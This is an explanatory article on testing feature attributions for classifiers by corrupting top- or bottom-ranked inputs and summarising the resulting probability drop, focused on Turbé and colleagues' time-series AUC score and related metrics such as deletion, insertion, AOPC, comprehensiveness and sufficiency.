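# Testing feature attributions by the drop in a model's score when inputs are corrupted, and the AUC and F1 summaries of that drop

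## What a feature attribution is and why it is tested by corrupting the input

A feature attribution gives each part of a model's input (a pixel, a word, a time step in a recording) a number, its relevance, for a single prediction. A high number marks a part that supposedly had a large influence on the prediction. Many methods compute these numbers, and they often disagree, so researchers need a way to tell good attributions from bad ones. A common test corrupts the parts that a method ranks highest, runs the model again and measures how far the probability of the predicted class falls. Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022) developed a form of this test for time series in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*. They summarise the results with two scores, the area under a curve of the drop (AUC) and a score modelled on the F1 measure that also takes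 into account the parts ranked lowest. The version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* came out in March 2023.

The models here are classifiers. A neural network that classifies computes a raw score $z_c$ for each class $c$, and a final step, the softmax, turns the raw scores into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With two classes, raw scores of 2 and 0 become probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. Turbé and colleagues compute both the attributions and the score drops from these probabilities, not from the raw scores. Because the probabilities sum to 1, the probability of a class can fall when the input loses evidence for that class or gains evidence for another.

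Attributions of this kind are post-hoc, meaning that the methods that produce them take a trained model and keep it fixed (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2023, *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models*). *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) formally defines an attribution for a network $F$ with outputs between 0 and 1 and an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$. It is a vector $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$ in which $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to $F(x)$, relative to a reference input $x'$. The reference input, usually called a baseline, represents the absence of information. For photographs, it might be an all-black image. A reference is hard to avoid because giving credit to a feature means comparing its presence with its absence.

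Relevance usually has a sign. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) treats positive relevance as evidence for the class and negative relevance as evidence against it.

Turbé and colleagues open with a medical example. They trained a Transformer, a type of network widely used for sequences, to detect right bundle branch block, a heart disease, from electrocardiograms. Their data held 6,877 recordings, 1,857 of them with the diagnosis, and each recording had twelve signals, or leads. For one patient, they plotted the relevance from four attribution methods over leads V1 and V2, with positive relevance in red and negative in blue. The four maps are very different, even though they explain the same prediction by the same model. One method puts its relevance on a single compact stretch of the heartbeat,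 while another scatters it with no clear region. A cardiologist who received only one of these maps would not know that the other methods had produced different ones.

### The six methods

Turbé and colleagues compare six methods in all:

- Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan and colleagues, follows a straight line from the reference input to the actual input, adds up the gradient of the output along the way, and multiplies by the distance each feature travelled: $a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$.
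- DeepLift, from Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, compares each neuron's activation with its activation on the reference input and passes the differences back through the network to the input features.
- Shapley Value Sampling switches features from their reference values to their actual values one at a time in random order, notes how much each switch changes the output, and averages over many orders; the exact average over all orders is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff.
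- KernelShap, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, estimates Shapley values by fitting a weighted linear regression to the model's outputs on many copies of the input with some features switched off.
- DeepLiftShap, which Lundberg and Lee call Deep SHAP, runs DeepLift against a whole collection of reference inputs and averages the results.
- GradShap adds noise to the input, picks a random point between the noisy input and a reference input, takes the gradient there, multiplies it by the difference between input and reference, and averages over many such draws (the description follows Captum's *attribution algorithms*, from the software library that Turbé and colleagues used).

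Methods disagree partly about what credit means. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with reference input $(0, 0)$ and actual input $(1, 3)$, so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients assigns the whole rise to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller of the two all along the straight line between the inputs. The Shapley value assigns half to each, because the output rises only when the second input is changed from 0 to its actual value, whichever input that is. They call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective". A corruption test can't settle it, because setting either input to 0 returns the output to 0 and both methods get a perfect score.

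Other disagreements look like estimation error. KernelShap and Shapley Value Sampling estimate the same quantity, and Turbé and colleagues gave both the same reference input (the average over samples at each time step). Yet these two methods produced the scattered map and the compact map in the electrocardiogram example. With thousands of inputs and a limited number of model runs, at least one of the estimates is presumably poor, and a test that could identify the poor one would be very useful here.

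### Why there is usually no answer key

The property being tested is faithfulness, meaning how well an attribution matches what the model used. Nobody can look up what the model used. If an attribution map assigns high relevance to something absurd, the attribution method may have failed, or the model may really be relying on it. Sundararajan and colleagues found it hard to distinguish these two cases by experiment.

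An obvious remedy is to build data in which the informative parts are known. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) did this in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* by planting a signal in chosen features at chosen times. But knowing where the signal is does not show which parts of it the network used. Although Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not need all the informative features, they grade attributions by precision and recall against the planted ones. Turbé and colleagues object that a model may use only a subset of the planted signal and may also use information from outside it. Low recall could then mean that the attribution is bad, or that it is good and the model ignored part of the signal.

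The other remedy, which was the early practice, is to ask people whether the map looks right. This tests plausibility, not faithfulness, and people can accept an unfaithful map or reject a faithful one.

An attribution can look wrong to a person and still be faithful to the model. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, imagine a photograph of a car on a road. If the classifier recognises the car partly by the road, a correct attribution should highlight the road, but a grader who compares it with a box drawn around the car will mark it down. Bach and colleagues found a real case in handwritten digits. For a 4, the strongest positive relevance was on the blank space at the top, because ink there would have closed the loop and made a 9. A grader who expected the relevance to be on the ink would have called that an error.

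An attribution can also look right but be unfaithful to the model. Turbé and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues in which certain methods produced maps that appealed to experts but did not depend on the model they were supposed to explain.

In the electrocardiogram example, the compact map from Shapley Value Sampling highlights a feature of the heartbeat that cardiologists use to diagnose right bundle branch block, and Turbé and colleagues note the match with interest. The match is encouraging about the model if the map is faithful, but it is weak evidence that the map is faithful. According to the same map, the model relies almost entirely on one lead, although common diagnostic criteria draw on others, so a strict cardiologist could equally have judged the map to be wrong.

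### From flipped pixels to corrupted time steps

To test an attribution without relying on human judgement, we can change the input and measure how the model's output changes. Bach and colleagues did this with the digit images in 2015. They scaled the images so that white was −1 and black was 1, then flipped pixels by multiplying them by −1. The prediction for the true digit fell sharply when they flipped the most relevant pixels first, but only slowly when they started with pixels whose relevance was close to zero. It also fell quickly when they flipped high-relevance pixels outside the ink, and the model classified 3s as 8s. This is decent evidence that the model was using those blank areas, even though the relevance assigned to them looked odd.

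Photographs are harder to corrupt because a pixel of grey road has no natural opposite. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015; journal version 2017) replaced squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random values, working down from the most relevant square, and compared the result with replacing squares in random order. The test used 5,040 images from each of three collections. On one collection, maps built from the plain gradient of the output did worse than the random order.

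Petsiuk and colleagues named their version deletion and added the reverse test, insertion, which starts from a blurred image and restores the most relevant pixels first. They plot the class probability itself, so a small area under the deletion curve indicates a good attribution. Turbé and colleagues plot the drop in probability instead, so for them a large area is good.

Some of the researchers who introduced these tests also developed attribution methods that did well on them, which raises the worry that the tests favor those methods. Bach, Samek and several of their co-authors had developed layer-wise relevance propagation, which ranked first in the comparison by Samek and colleagues. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced deletion in the same paper as their own attribution method, which matched or beat its rivals. Samek and colleagues respond that their test assumes only that a good map ranks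 pixels by relevance to the classification, and uses nothing specific to their method. That seems right, though it may not fully settle the worry.

Schlegel, Arnout and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of XAI Methods on Time Series*, took the idea to time series, where eyeballing a map is even less use because experts often cannot read the raw signal. They changed the time points whose relevance passed a threshold, for example the top tenth, and measured the model's accuracy over the whole altered test set, where the image tests had followed the score for each image. They wrote down what should happen if the attribution is correct:

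$$qm(t) \;\geq\; qm(t_r^c) \;>\; qm(t^c)$$

Here $qm$ is the quality measure, such as accuracy, $t$ is the original series, $t_r^c$ is the series with randomly chosen points changed, and $t^c$ is the series with the same number of relevant points changed.

The results, averaged over ten datasets, show that the test depends heavily on what replaces the corrupted points. When stretches of the series were replaced with their mean, a convolutional network's normalised loss of accuracy was 0.10 for random positions and between 0.17 and 0.41 for the five attribution methods, which separated the methods from chance. Inverting single time points did not separate them, since the loss was 0.45 for random points and 0.46 for the best of the five methods.

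### The assumption behind the test

All these tests share one assumption: corrupting what the model used should lower its score more than corrupting what it ignored. Let $U$ be a set of input parts that the model used and $V$ an equally large set that it ignored, and write $S(\bar{X}_U)$ and $S(\bar{X}_V)$ for the probability of the predicted class after corrupting each. The assumption is then

$$S(\bar{X}_U) < S(\bar{X}_V).$$

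If a model uses part of an input, corrupting that part should lower the model's score. The test relies on the reverse inference, that a large drop in the score means the attribution found the parts that mattered. This inference is reasonable as long as corrupting the parts the model uses reliably causes large drops and little else does, but neither condition is guaranteed.

Shrikumar and colleagues give a small network that breaks the second condition. It computes $y = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - i_1 - i_2)$, and both inputs equal 1, so $y = 1$. Setting either input to 0 leaves $y$ at 1 because the other is enough, but setting both to 0 takes $y$ to 0. Corrupting many parts together, as the tests above do, reduces this problem but does not remove it. If a ranking puts $i_1$ at the top and its backup $i_2$ near the bottom, the score will not drop until late in the test, even though $i_1$ was ranked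 correctly.

The main alternative explanation for a large drop, which Sundararajan and colleagues raised in 2017, is that the network never saw anything like the corrupted input in training. This does not obviously explain a result from Ismail and colleagues. They filled the corrupted positions with values from the same process that had generated the original data, so the corrupted inputs should have stayed fairly similar to the training inputs. Yet the methods with the steepest loss of accuracy mostly had the lowest precision and recall against the planted signal. Either the models were not using the planted signal in the way the grading presupposes, or a steep drop is weaker evidence of faithfulness than the assumption implies.

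## From a ranking of inputs to a drop in the predicted probability

The strength of the evidence from a steep drop depends on which points the tester corrupts, in what order, and how many at a time. Turbé and colleagues make these choices as follows, taking one input and one attribution method at a time.

The input $X$ consists of $M$ signals with $T$ time steps each, which makes $N = M \times T$ points. Their synthetic data, for example, has six signals of 500 steps, or 3,000 points. Write $r_{m,t}$ for the relevance of signal $m$ at time step $t$. Turbé and colleagues keep only the points with positive relevance, the set $R^+$, because they want to know what the network used for its prediction and not what counted against it. They rank these points and corrupt a share $k$ of them. In top-first order they start with the highest relevance and work down. In bottom-first order they start with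 the lowest positive relevance and work up. (The literature also uses the names "most relevant first" and "least relevant first", or MoRF and LeRF.) Each corrupted point gets a random draw from $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$, the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which suits the data because the researchers normalised the signals beforehand. For top-first order this gives

$$\bar{x}_{m,t} = \begin{cases} x_{m,t} & \text{if } r_{m,t} < Q_{R^+}(1-k) \\ \text{a draw from } \mathcal{N}(0,1) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

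where $Q_{R^+}(1-k)$ is the relevance that separates the top share $k$ of $R^+$ from the rest.

They do this for $k$ = 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95 per cent, and finally for 100 per cent, starting each time from the original input. With eleven levels and two orders, every input needs 22 extra runs of the model for each attribution method. After each run they compute the normalised score drop

$$\tilde{S}(\bar{X}) = \frac{S(X) - S(\bar{X})}{S(X)}.$$

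Here $S$ is the probability that the model assigns to the class it predicted for the original input. That class stays fixed even if the model's prediction changes as more of the input is corrupted.

The printed equation for bottom-first order contradicts the text of the same article. In the text, both orders draw only on points with positive relevance, but the equation replaces every point whose relevance is not above the $k$ quantile of $R^+$, including all points with zero or negative relevance. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (Wei, Turbé and Mengaldo, 2024) gives a formula for bottom-first order that agrees with the text, and the example below uses that formula.

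### An example with ten time steps

Suppose a signal has ten time steps, and an attribution method gives positive relevance to five of them, labelled a to e from most to least relevant. The model's original probability for its predicted class is 0.90. Since there are five points to corrupt, $k$ moves in steps of 20 per cent. The probabilities are invented.

| Points corrupted | $k$ | Share of all ten steps | Top-first: probability | Top-first: $\tilde{S}$ | Bottom-first: probability | Bottom-first: $\tilde{S}$ |
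|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 1 | 20% | 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.855 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.4 | 0.225 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 100% | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.80 |

Plotting $\tilde{S}$ against the share of all ten steps gives two score-drop curves. As they should for a good ranking, the top-first curve rises quickly and then flattens, while the bottom-first curve stays near zero until the end.

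Both curves end at 0.80 because the same five points are corrupted at $k$ = 100% in either order. With fresh random draws, the two ends would differ a little for a single input. The final height depends on which points the method marked as positive, and their order affects only the path to it. If the method had ranked the same five points in reverse, the two curves would swap places.

The drop in probability from corrupting a single point can depend on when it is corrupted. Corrupting point a first lowers the probability by 0.36, from 0.90 to 0.54. Corrupting it last lowers the probability by 0.45, from 0.63 to 0.18. Neither drop is the true effect of a, and the first is presumably smaller because the model can still use the other four points.

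The test also uses only the order of the relevances, not their sizes. Relevances of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 would give the same curves as 100, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Turbé and colleagues test the sizes separately by comparing the share of positive relevance corrupted so far with the share of the final drop reached. In the example, corrupting *a* produces half of the final drop (0.36 out of 0.72), so *a* should hold half of the positive relevance. None of the six methods they tested followed this rule. They conclude that the relevances work more as a ranking than as a measure of how much each point contributes. This is a reason to test the ranking, but also a reason not to read the numbers in a relevance map literally.

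### Why the horizontal axis counts all points

The percentage $k$ is a share of the positively relevant points, but the horizontal axis of the curve shows the corrupted share of all points in the input, $\tilde{N} = \bar{N}/N$, where $\bar{N}$ is the number of corrupted points and $N$ is the total. The two differ because the number of positively relevant points varies between attribution methods.

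If one method marks 200 points of a 1,000-point series as positive and another marks 600, then at $k$ = 25% the tester corrupts 50 points for the first method and 150 for the second. The axis shows $\tilde{N}$, so these results sit at 0.05 and 0.15, and a reader can compare the two methods' drops at equal amounts of corruption. If the axis showed $k$, the second method would have an advantage merely because the tester had corrupted three times as many points.

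Corrupting a fixed number of points at each level would avoid the need for two counts, but the first method would run out of positive points after 200. Wei and colleagues say they use percentages because the number of positive points varies.

To draw one curve for a whole test set, Wei and colleagues take the mean drop over all inputs at each level of $k$ and plot it against the mean share of points corrupted. If $k$ = 45% means 10% of all points for one input and 40% for another, the curve shows their average drop at 25%, an amount of corruption that neither input received. The curve also ends well before 1. Turbé and colleagues observed that the methods rarely gave positive relevance to more than 80% of the points in an input, and in the example above the curve stops at 0.5. Computing an area therefore requires a rule for the missing part.

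### What values the drop can take

A drop of 0 means that corruption left the probability unchanged, and a drop of 1 means that the probability fell to zero. If corruption makes the model more confident, the drop is negative. A rise from 0.6 to 0.9 gives

$$\tilde{S} = \frac{0.6 - 0.9}{0.6} = -0.5.$$

This can happen when a method gives positive relevance to points that counted against the prediction, or when the random values look like evidence for it.

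The range of $\tilde{S}$ is asymmetric because its upper limit is always 1, while its lower limit, $1 - 1/S(X)$, depends on the original probability. The lowest possible value is −0.11 when the original probability is 0.90 and −1 when it is 0.50. With ten classes, the predicted class might have a probability of only 0.2, and the lowest possible value is then −4. In an average, one prediction whose probability starts low and rises close to 1 under corruption can therefore cancel several large drops.

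Dividing by $S(X)$ expresses the drop as a fraction of the original probability, so falls from 0.90 to 0.45 and from 0.60 to 0.30 both count as 0.5. Samek and colleagues do not divide, so in their image test the same falls would count as 0.45 and 0.30. For a single input, division does not change which attribution method ranks higher, because the divisor is the same for every method. It can change that ranking when the tester averages over inputs, because it gives more weight to predictions with a lower original probability.

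The drop also depends on the number of classes. Suppose the original probability is 0.95 and corruption removes all useful information, so that the model spreads its probability evenly over the classes. With two classes, the probability falls to 0.5 and the drop is 0.47. With ten classes, it falls to 0.1 and the drop is 0.89. Raw drops are therefore not comparable across datasets with different numbers of classes.

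The drop can be larger than an even spread would produce, though. All three classification tasks in Turbé and colleagues have two classes, so an even spread would leave the predicted class with a probability of 0.5. For a Transformer on the synthetic data, the top-first drop averaged 0.94 over the whole horizontal axis with two of the attribution methods, so the predicted class must have kept an average probability of about 0.06 or less. The corruption mostly made the Transformer confident in the other class.

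### Probabilities, raw scores and accuracy

Turbé and colleagues use probabilities rather than raw class scores, or logits, citing Srinivas and Fleuret (2021), who argue that raw scores relate to a generative model that is uninformative about how the classifier tells the classes apart. The earlier example, with raw scores of 2 and 0 and a probability of 0.88 for the first class, shows how raw scores can mislead. If corruption lowers both scores by 1.5, the first class's score falls by three quarters, but its probability is still 0.88 and the model's decision is unchanged. Raw scores can also be zero or negative, and the formula for $\tilde{S}$ would then make no sense because it divides by the score.

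Probabilities have the opposite weakness, because when they are near 1 they barely change even if the raw scores change a lot. Raw scores of 8 and 0 for two classes give the first class a probability of 0.9997. If corruption lowers the first score to 4, its lead over the other class is halved, but the probability is still 0.982 and $\tilde{S}$ is only 0.018.

Accuracy, the measure that Schlegel and colleagues used, is a third option, and Turbé and colleagues plot it alongside the score drop. It changes only when the prediction goes from right to wrong or back. If the ten-step example has two classes and the original prediction is correct, the top-first fall from 0.90 to 0.54 leaves accuracy unchanged. The next fall, to 0.36, makes the prediction wrong, and the steps after that don't change accuracy. In bottom-first order, the prediction becomes wrong only at the last point. But a fall from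 0.52 to 0.48 counts as a full error, even though $\tilde{S}$ is only 0.08.

The score drop therefore gives more information per input than accuracy does, which is useful when the test set is small. It also needs no correct labels, because it tracks the class the model predicted. That seems the right target for explaining a prediction, since wrong predictions need explaining too. With accuracy, corruption that happens to correct a wrong prediction oddly counts as an improvement. Still, accuracy has an obvious practical meaning, and a large average score drop with little loss of accuracy would suggest that the model became less confident but mostly predicted the same classes.

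### Points, segments and steps

Turbé and colleagues rank and corrupt single points, so the corrupted points may be scattered over the series. Neighbouring time steps usually resemble each other, so a model may be able to make up for a missing point from the points around it. Zhao and colleagues describe a variant that reverses a stretch of the series after a highly relevant point, to account for the dependence between time steps. Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2024), in *Improving the Evaluation and Actionability of Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series*, examined the test of Turbé and colleagues and, according to *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025), extended it by corrupting the series in chunks and averaging over several kinds of replacement value.

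Segments can also enter earlier, when the attribution method saves time by computing one relevance for a whole stretch of the series. The test still needs a relevance for each point, and giving every point the full value of its segment distorts the ranking. Suppose a segment of 50 points has a relevance of 0.5 and a segment of 10 points has 0.2. If each point inherits the full value, the long segment ranks first. If the value is divided equally among the points, each gets 0.01 in the long segment and 0.02 in the short one, so the short segment ranks first. Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, found that dividing the value improved the evaluation scores in the vast majority of cases. This makes sense because the horizontal axis counts points, and a high curve comes from corrupting the points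 that each lower the model's score the most. They also found that the number of segments mattered more than the algorithm that placed the boundaries, and that segments of equal length were usually the best choice.

The step size limits how finely the test can distinguish rankings. In a series of 3,000 points, half of them positive, the first step of Turbé and colleagues corrupts 75 points. If the model relies on 20 points, every method that places those 20 in its top 75 gets the same first result. Smaller steps take more computing time. Samek and colleagues replaced one square at a time, each covering 0.157% of the image, and repeated the process ten times to even out the randomness of the replacement values. With 5,040 images and 100 squares per image, each ranking required about five million model runs, and two such experiments took roughly 36 hours on a 20-core workstation. *Inherently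 Interpretable Time Series Classification via Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Cheung and colleagues, 2023) removes 5% of the series at each step, up to a limit of 50%, so each ranking needs only ten runs per series.

These tests also differ in when they stop. Samek and colleagues stopped after 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image, because they cared about the highly relevant regions, not the order of the irrelevant ones. Turbé and colleagues stopped once they had corrupted every point with a positive attribution, so the attribution method determines how much of the input is corrupted. Stopping early focuses the test on the top of the ranking, where users of relevance maps tend to look, but it can fail to detect that a method ranked an important point far down.

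### Leaving out negative relevance

Turbé and colleagues discard negative relevance, which leaves part of each map untested. If a method wrongly gives negative relevance to a point that the model relied on, they never corrupt that point. The error shows up only indirectly, as a smaller drop at the end of the curve. Papadeas and colleagues similarly point out that when many segments have negative relevance, corrupting only the positive ones may not change the prediction much.

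They compare this with another test, AUC Difference, which ranks points by the absolute value of their relevance. That ranking includes every point, but it mixes two kinds of influence. A point with relevance −0.3 is corrupted before a point with relevance 0.2, although corrupting a point that counts against the prediction should raise the probability. A correct attribution can therefore produce a negative drop at the start of its curve. A tester could instead rank all points by signed relevance, so that those with negative relevance come last. In top-first order, the probability should then fall and later recover, which would test both the positive and negative parts of the map. Keeping only the positive points seems defensible for the narrower question of what supported the prediction.

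### The random-order control

Corrupting any set of points will cause some drop, so a curve means little without a comparison. Turbé and colleagues therefore add a control by assigning relevance at random and running the same procedure. If a method's top-first curve does not rise above the control's, the tester has learned nothing about the model from that method's ranking.

The control's score varies widely between models and datasets. Random relevance has an area under the top-first curve of 0.407 for the Transformer on the synthetic data but only 0.047 for a convolutional network on electrocardiograms. DeepLift's area of 0.28 on the electrocardiograms is about six times the random level there, but would be well below random for the Transformer. Samek and colleagues saw a similar pattern in photographs. Their attribution methods had a smaller lead over random order on cluttered scenes,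 where evidence for the class lies almost everywhere in the image, than on pictures of objects, where the background matters less.

Turbé and colleagues write that corrupting the most relevant points systematically produced a larger drop than corrupting random ones. Their results for KernelShap are hard to reconcile with this. Its area is smaller than the area for random corruption in four of the nine combinations of network and dataset, including the Transformer on the synthetic data (0.362 against 0.407). Some of the gaps are small enough to be noise, such as 0.150 against 0.156, but KernelShap never beats random corruption by much either. The other five methods beat it in all nine combinations. KernelShap's weaker results fit the suspicion that its scattered map in the electrocardiogram example was a poor estimate.

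Early and colleagues build the control into the score by subtracting the average result of three random orders, so a negative score means worse than random. They applied this to SHAP, the Shapley-value approach of Lundberg and Lee, estimating the explanations from 500 random samples for series of 1,008 time points. Even with the most favourable version of each network, the score was negative for two of the three networks. They attribute this to the huge number of possible combinations of time points, of which 500 samples cover very few. Their scores for other methods reach 24.9, whereas a difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1, so their numbers aren't directly comparable with those of Turbé and colleagues.

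The random-order control scatters the corrupted points over the whole series, while an attribution method may concentrate them in one stretch. If a block of noise disturbs a model more than the same number of isolated noisy points, a method that ranks neighboring points together will beat the control even when it ranks the wrong stretch highest. A stricter control would corrupt randomly placed blocks of the same lengths as those in the method's ranking.

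## The area under the score-drop curve

A score-drop curve gives a drop for every level of corruption, which is too much to compare at a glance for six attribution methods on several networks and datasets. Turbé and colleagues therefore reduce the top-first curve to the area beneath it:

$$AUC\,\tilde{S}_{\text{top}} = \int_0^1 \tilde{S}\; d\tilde{N}$$

Here $\tilde{N}$ is again the corrupted share of all points in the input and $\tilde{S}$ the normalised drop. Because the horizontal axis has length 1, the area equals the average height of the curve. An area of 0.7 means the predicted class lost 70% of its original probability on average over the axis. A larger area is better. This AUC is unrelated to the area under the ROC curve, which plots a classifier's true positives against its false positives.

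### The extension to the right edge

The measured curve usually stops before $\tilde{N} = 1$, so Turbé and colleagues extend it flat to $\tilde{N} = 1$ by adding a point there at the height of the last measured drop. They want to favour methods that reach a large drop with few positive points.

Without the extension, a method that has to corrupt more of the input to reach the same drop could score higher. Suppose the drop rises in a straight line to 0.8 for two methods, but one has corrupted 20% of the input by then and the other 60%. The areas under their measured curves are 0.08 and 0.24. With the extension, the areas are 0.72 and 0.56, so the method that corrupted less of the input scores higher.

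In the ten-step example from the previous section, the top-first drops were 0, 0.40, 0.60, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80, at intervals of 0.1. Joining them with straight lines makes five trapezoids, whose total area is

$$0.1 \times (0.200 + 0.500 + 0.650 + 0.725 + 0.775) = 0.285.$$

The extension covers the other half of the axis at a height of 0.80. This adds 0.400 and brings the score to 0.685, so 58% of the score comes from a region where nobody ran the model.

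Read literally, the extension assumes that corrupting the remaining points would change nothing. That is doubtful, because corrupting those with negative relevance should raise the probability. If every point were corrupted, the input would be pure noise, and the curves of all methods would end at about the same height. If the model gives the class a probability of 0.45 on pure noise, the drop is 0.50, and a straight line from 0.80 down to 0.50 would add 0.325 to the area instead of 0.400.

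A fairer reading may be that the extension is a bonus for marking a small set of points that matters a lot. But then the score combines the quality of the ranking with the total effect of the marked set, and in the example the total effect contributes more. If the method had ranked the same five points in reverse order, the measured part would fall to 0.085, but the score would still be 0.485, or 71% of the score for the original order. Since the attribution methods rarely marked more than 80% of the points, the extension normally covers at least a fifth of the axis.

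### Different curves with the same area

Compare the example, now called method A, with an invented method B that marks a different set of five points:

| Share of input corrupted | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Measured area | Extension | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop with method A | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.285 | 0.400 | 0.685 |
| Drop with method B | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.235 | 0.450 | 0.685 |

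The curves cross between 0.3 and 0.4, but their totals are equal, so the score doesn't distinguish A from B. A is much better for a user who looks only at the brightest spot on a relevance map, because its top point alone accounts for a drop of 0.40, while a user who wants to know everything the prediction rested on may prefer B.

A small gain in the last drop can also outweigh a larger loss in an early one. Each of the first four drops has a weight of 0.1 in the total, but the last has a weight of 0.55 because it also sets the height of the extension. Raising the last drop by 0.02 therefore offsets lowering the first by 0.11.

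The tie between A and B depends on details that have little to do with either ranking. If the series gains ten time steps that the model ignores and neither method marks, the five marked points make up a quarter of the twenty steps, the extension covers the other three quarters, and B scores higher, by 0.793 to 0.743. With the original ten steps, A scores higher if the tester stops at 0.5 and leaves out the extension. The step size also matters, because a straight line between two measurements runs below a curve that rises fast and then flattens. With measurements only at 0 and 0.5, A would score 0.600 and B 0.675. That case is extreme, but any large first step creates a milder bias against steep early drops.

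### Deletion, insertion and the area over the perturbation curve

Several other scores summarise the same kind of curve, but they differ in the quantity plotted and in whether a higher or lower score is better. $S_{\text{top}}(\phi)$ and $S_{\text{bottom}}(\phi)$ denote the probability of the predicted class after corrupting a share $\phi$ of the input in top-first and bottom-first order, respectively.

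| Score | Formula | Better |
|---|---|---|
| $AUC\,\tilde{S}_{\text{top}}$ | $\int_0^1 \frac{S(X) - S_{\text{top}}(\phi)}{S(X)}\,d\phi$ | higher |
| Deletion AUC | $\int_0^1 S_{\text{top}}(\phi)\,d\phi$ | lower |
| Insertion AUC | $\int_0^1 S_{\text{bottom}}(1-\phi)\,d\phi$ | higher |
| AOPC | average of $S(X) - S_{\text{top}}$ over the steps | higher |
| Comprehensiveness | $S(X) - S(\text{input without its top-ranked parts})$ | higher |
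| Sufficiency | $S(X) - S(\text{top-ranked parts alone})$ | lower |

With the same corrupted inputs, the first two rows carry the same information about a single prediction, because

$$AUC\,\tilde{S}_{\text{top}} = 1 - \frac{\text{deletion AUC}}{S(X)}.$$

The ten-step example, extension included, has a deletion AUC of 0.2835, and $1 - 0.2835/0.90$ is again 0.685.

The formula for insertion holds even though the test adds pixels instead of corrupting them. If the starting canvas matches the replacement values, an image with its top 30% of pixels restored is the same as one with its bottom 70% deleted, so insertion follows the bottom-first curve from right to left.

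In practice, the starting canvas for insertion differs from the replacement values for deletion. Petsiuk and colleagues insert pixels into a blurred image because shapes on a plain canvas can mislead a classifier, which may take an oval patch for a balloon. For deletion they use a constant value, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. The two areas therefore differ in more than the order of corruption, and the replacement's effect on the model is a separate problem.

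Maps that do well on deletion may not do well on insertion, and vice versa. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) varied the grid coarseness of its own attribution method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Sharper maps did better on deletion, and more spread-out maps did better on insertion. The paper argues that deletion is preferable because it tests images close to the original, whereas insertion starts from an arbitrary canvas. But only the images at the left end of the deletion curve are close to the original. Those at the right end are as far from it as any canvas, and the area counts both ends equally.

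Deletion curves with different shapes can have the same area, so the area alone does not show how quickly the score falls. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) interprets a deletion AUC of 0.27 for a photograph of an albatross as meaning that about 27% of the pixels must be removed before the classifier stops recognizing the bird entirely. That would be exact if the probability stayed at 1 up to that point and then dropped straight to 0. But the area is also 0.27 if the probability falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 over the first 54% of the pixels, or if it drops to 0.27 immediately and stays there.

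The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, comes from Samek and colleagues. For one image and $L$ steps it is

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\left[f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\right],$$

where $f$ is the model's score for the class, $x^{(0)}$ the original image and $x^{(k)}$ the image after $k$ steps. They then average over images. The term for $k=0$ is always zero. In the ten-step example the falls in probability are 0.36, 0.54, 0.63, 0.675 and 0.72, which gives an AOPC of 0.488. Stopping after two steps gives 0.30.

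*xAI-CV* (Nguyen, Pham and Vo, 2025), a survey of explanation methods for images, gives the formula without the zero term and divides by $L$, which changes 0.488 to 0.585. This choice does not affect which method scores best when all use the same number of steps, but it makes numbers from different papers hard to compare. The survey concludes that none of these metrics is an absolute standard.

Samek and colleagues plot AOPC against the number of steps instead of choosing a single stopping point. On one of their photograph collections, they describe plain-gradient maps as clearly better than random order "at least initially". A single value from the end of the run might not show that early lead. *TimeREISE* (2022), which introduces an attribution method for time series, computes its deletion and insertion areas from accuracy instead of probability.

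### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency for text

Research on text uses the measures in the last two rows of the table, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) introduced them with a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. Comprehensiveness tests whether the selected words include everything the model needed. The tester removes them and records the fall in the probability of the predicted class, which should be large. Sufficiency tests whether those words are enough on their own. The tester keeps only them, and the fall should be small. Keeping the top 20% of words means removing the bottom 80%, so sufficiency belongs to the bottom-first curve, as insertion does.

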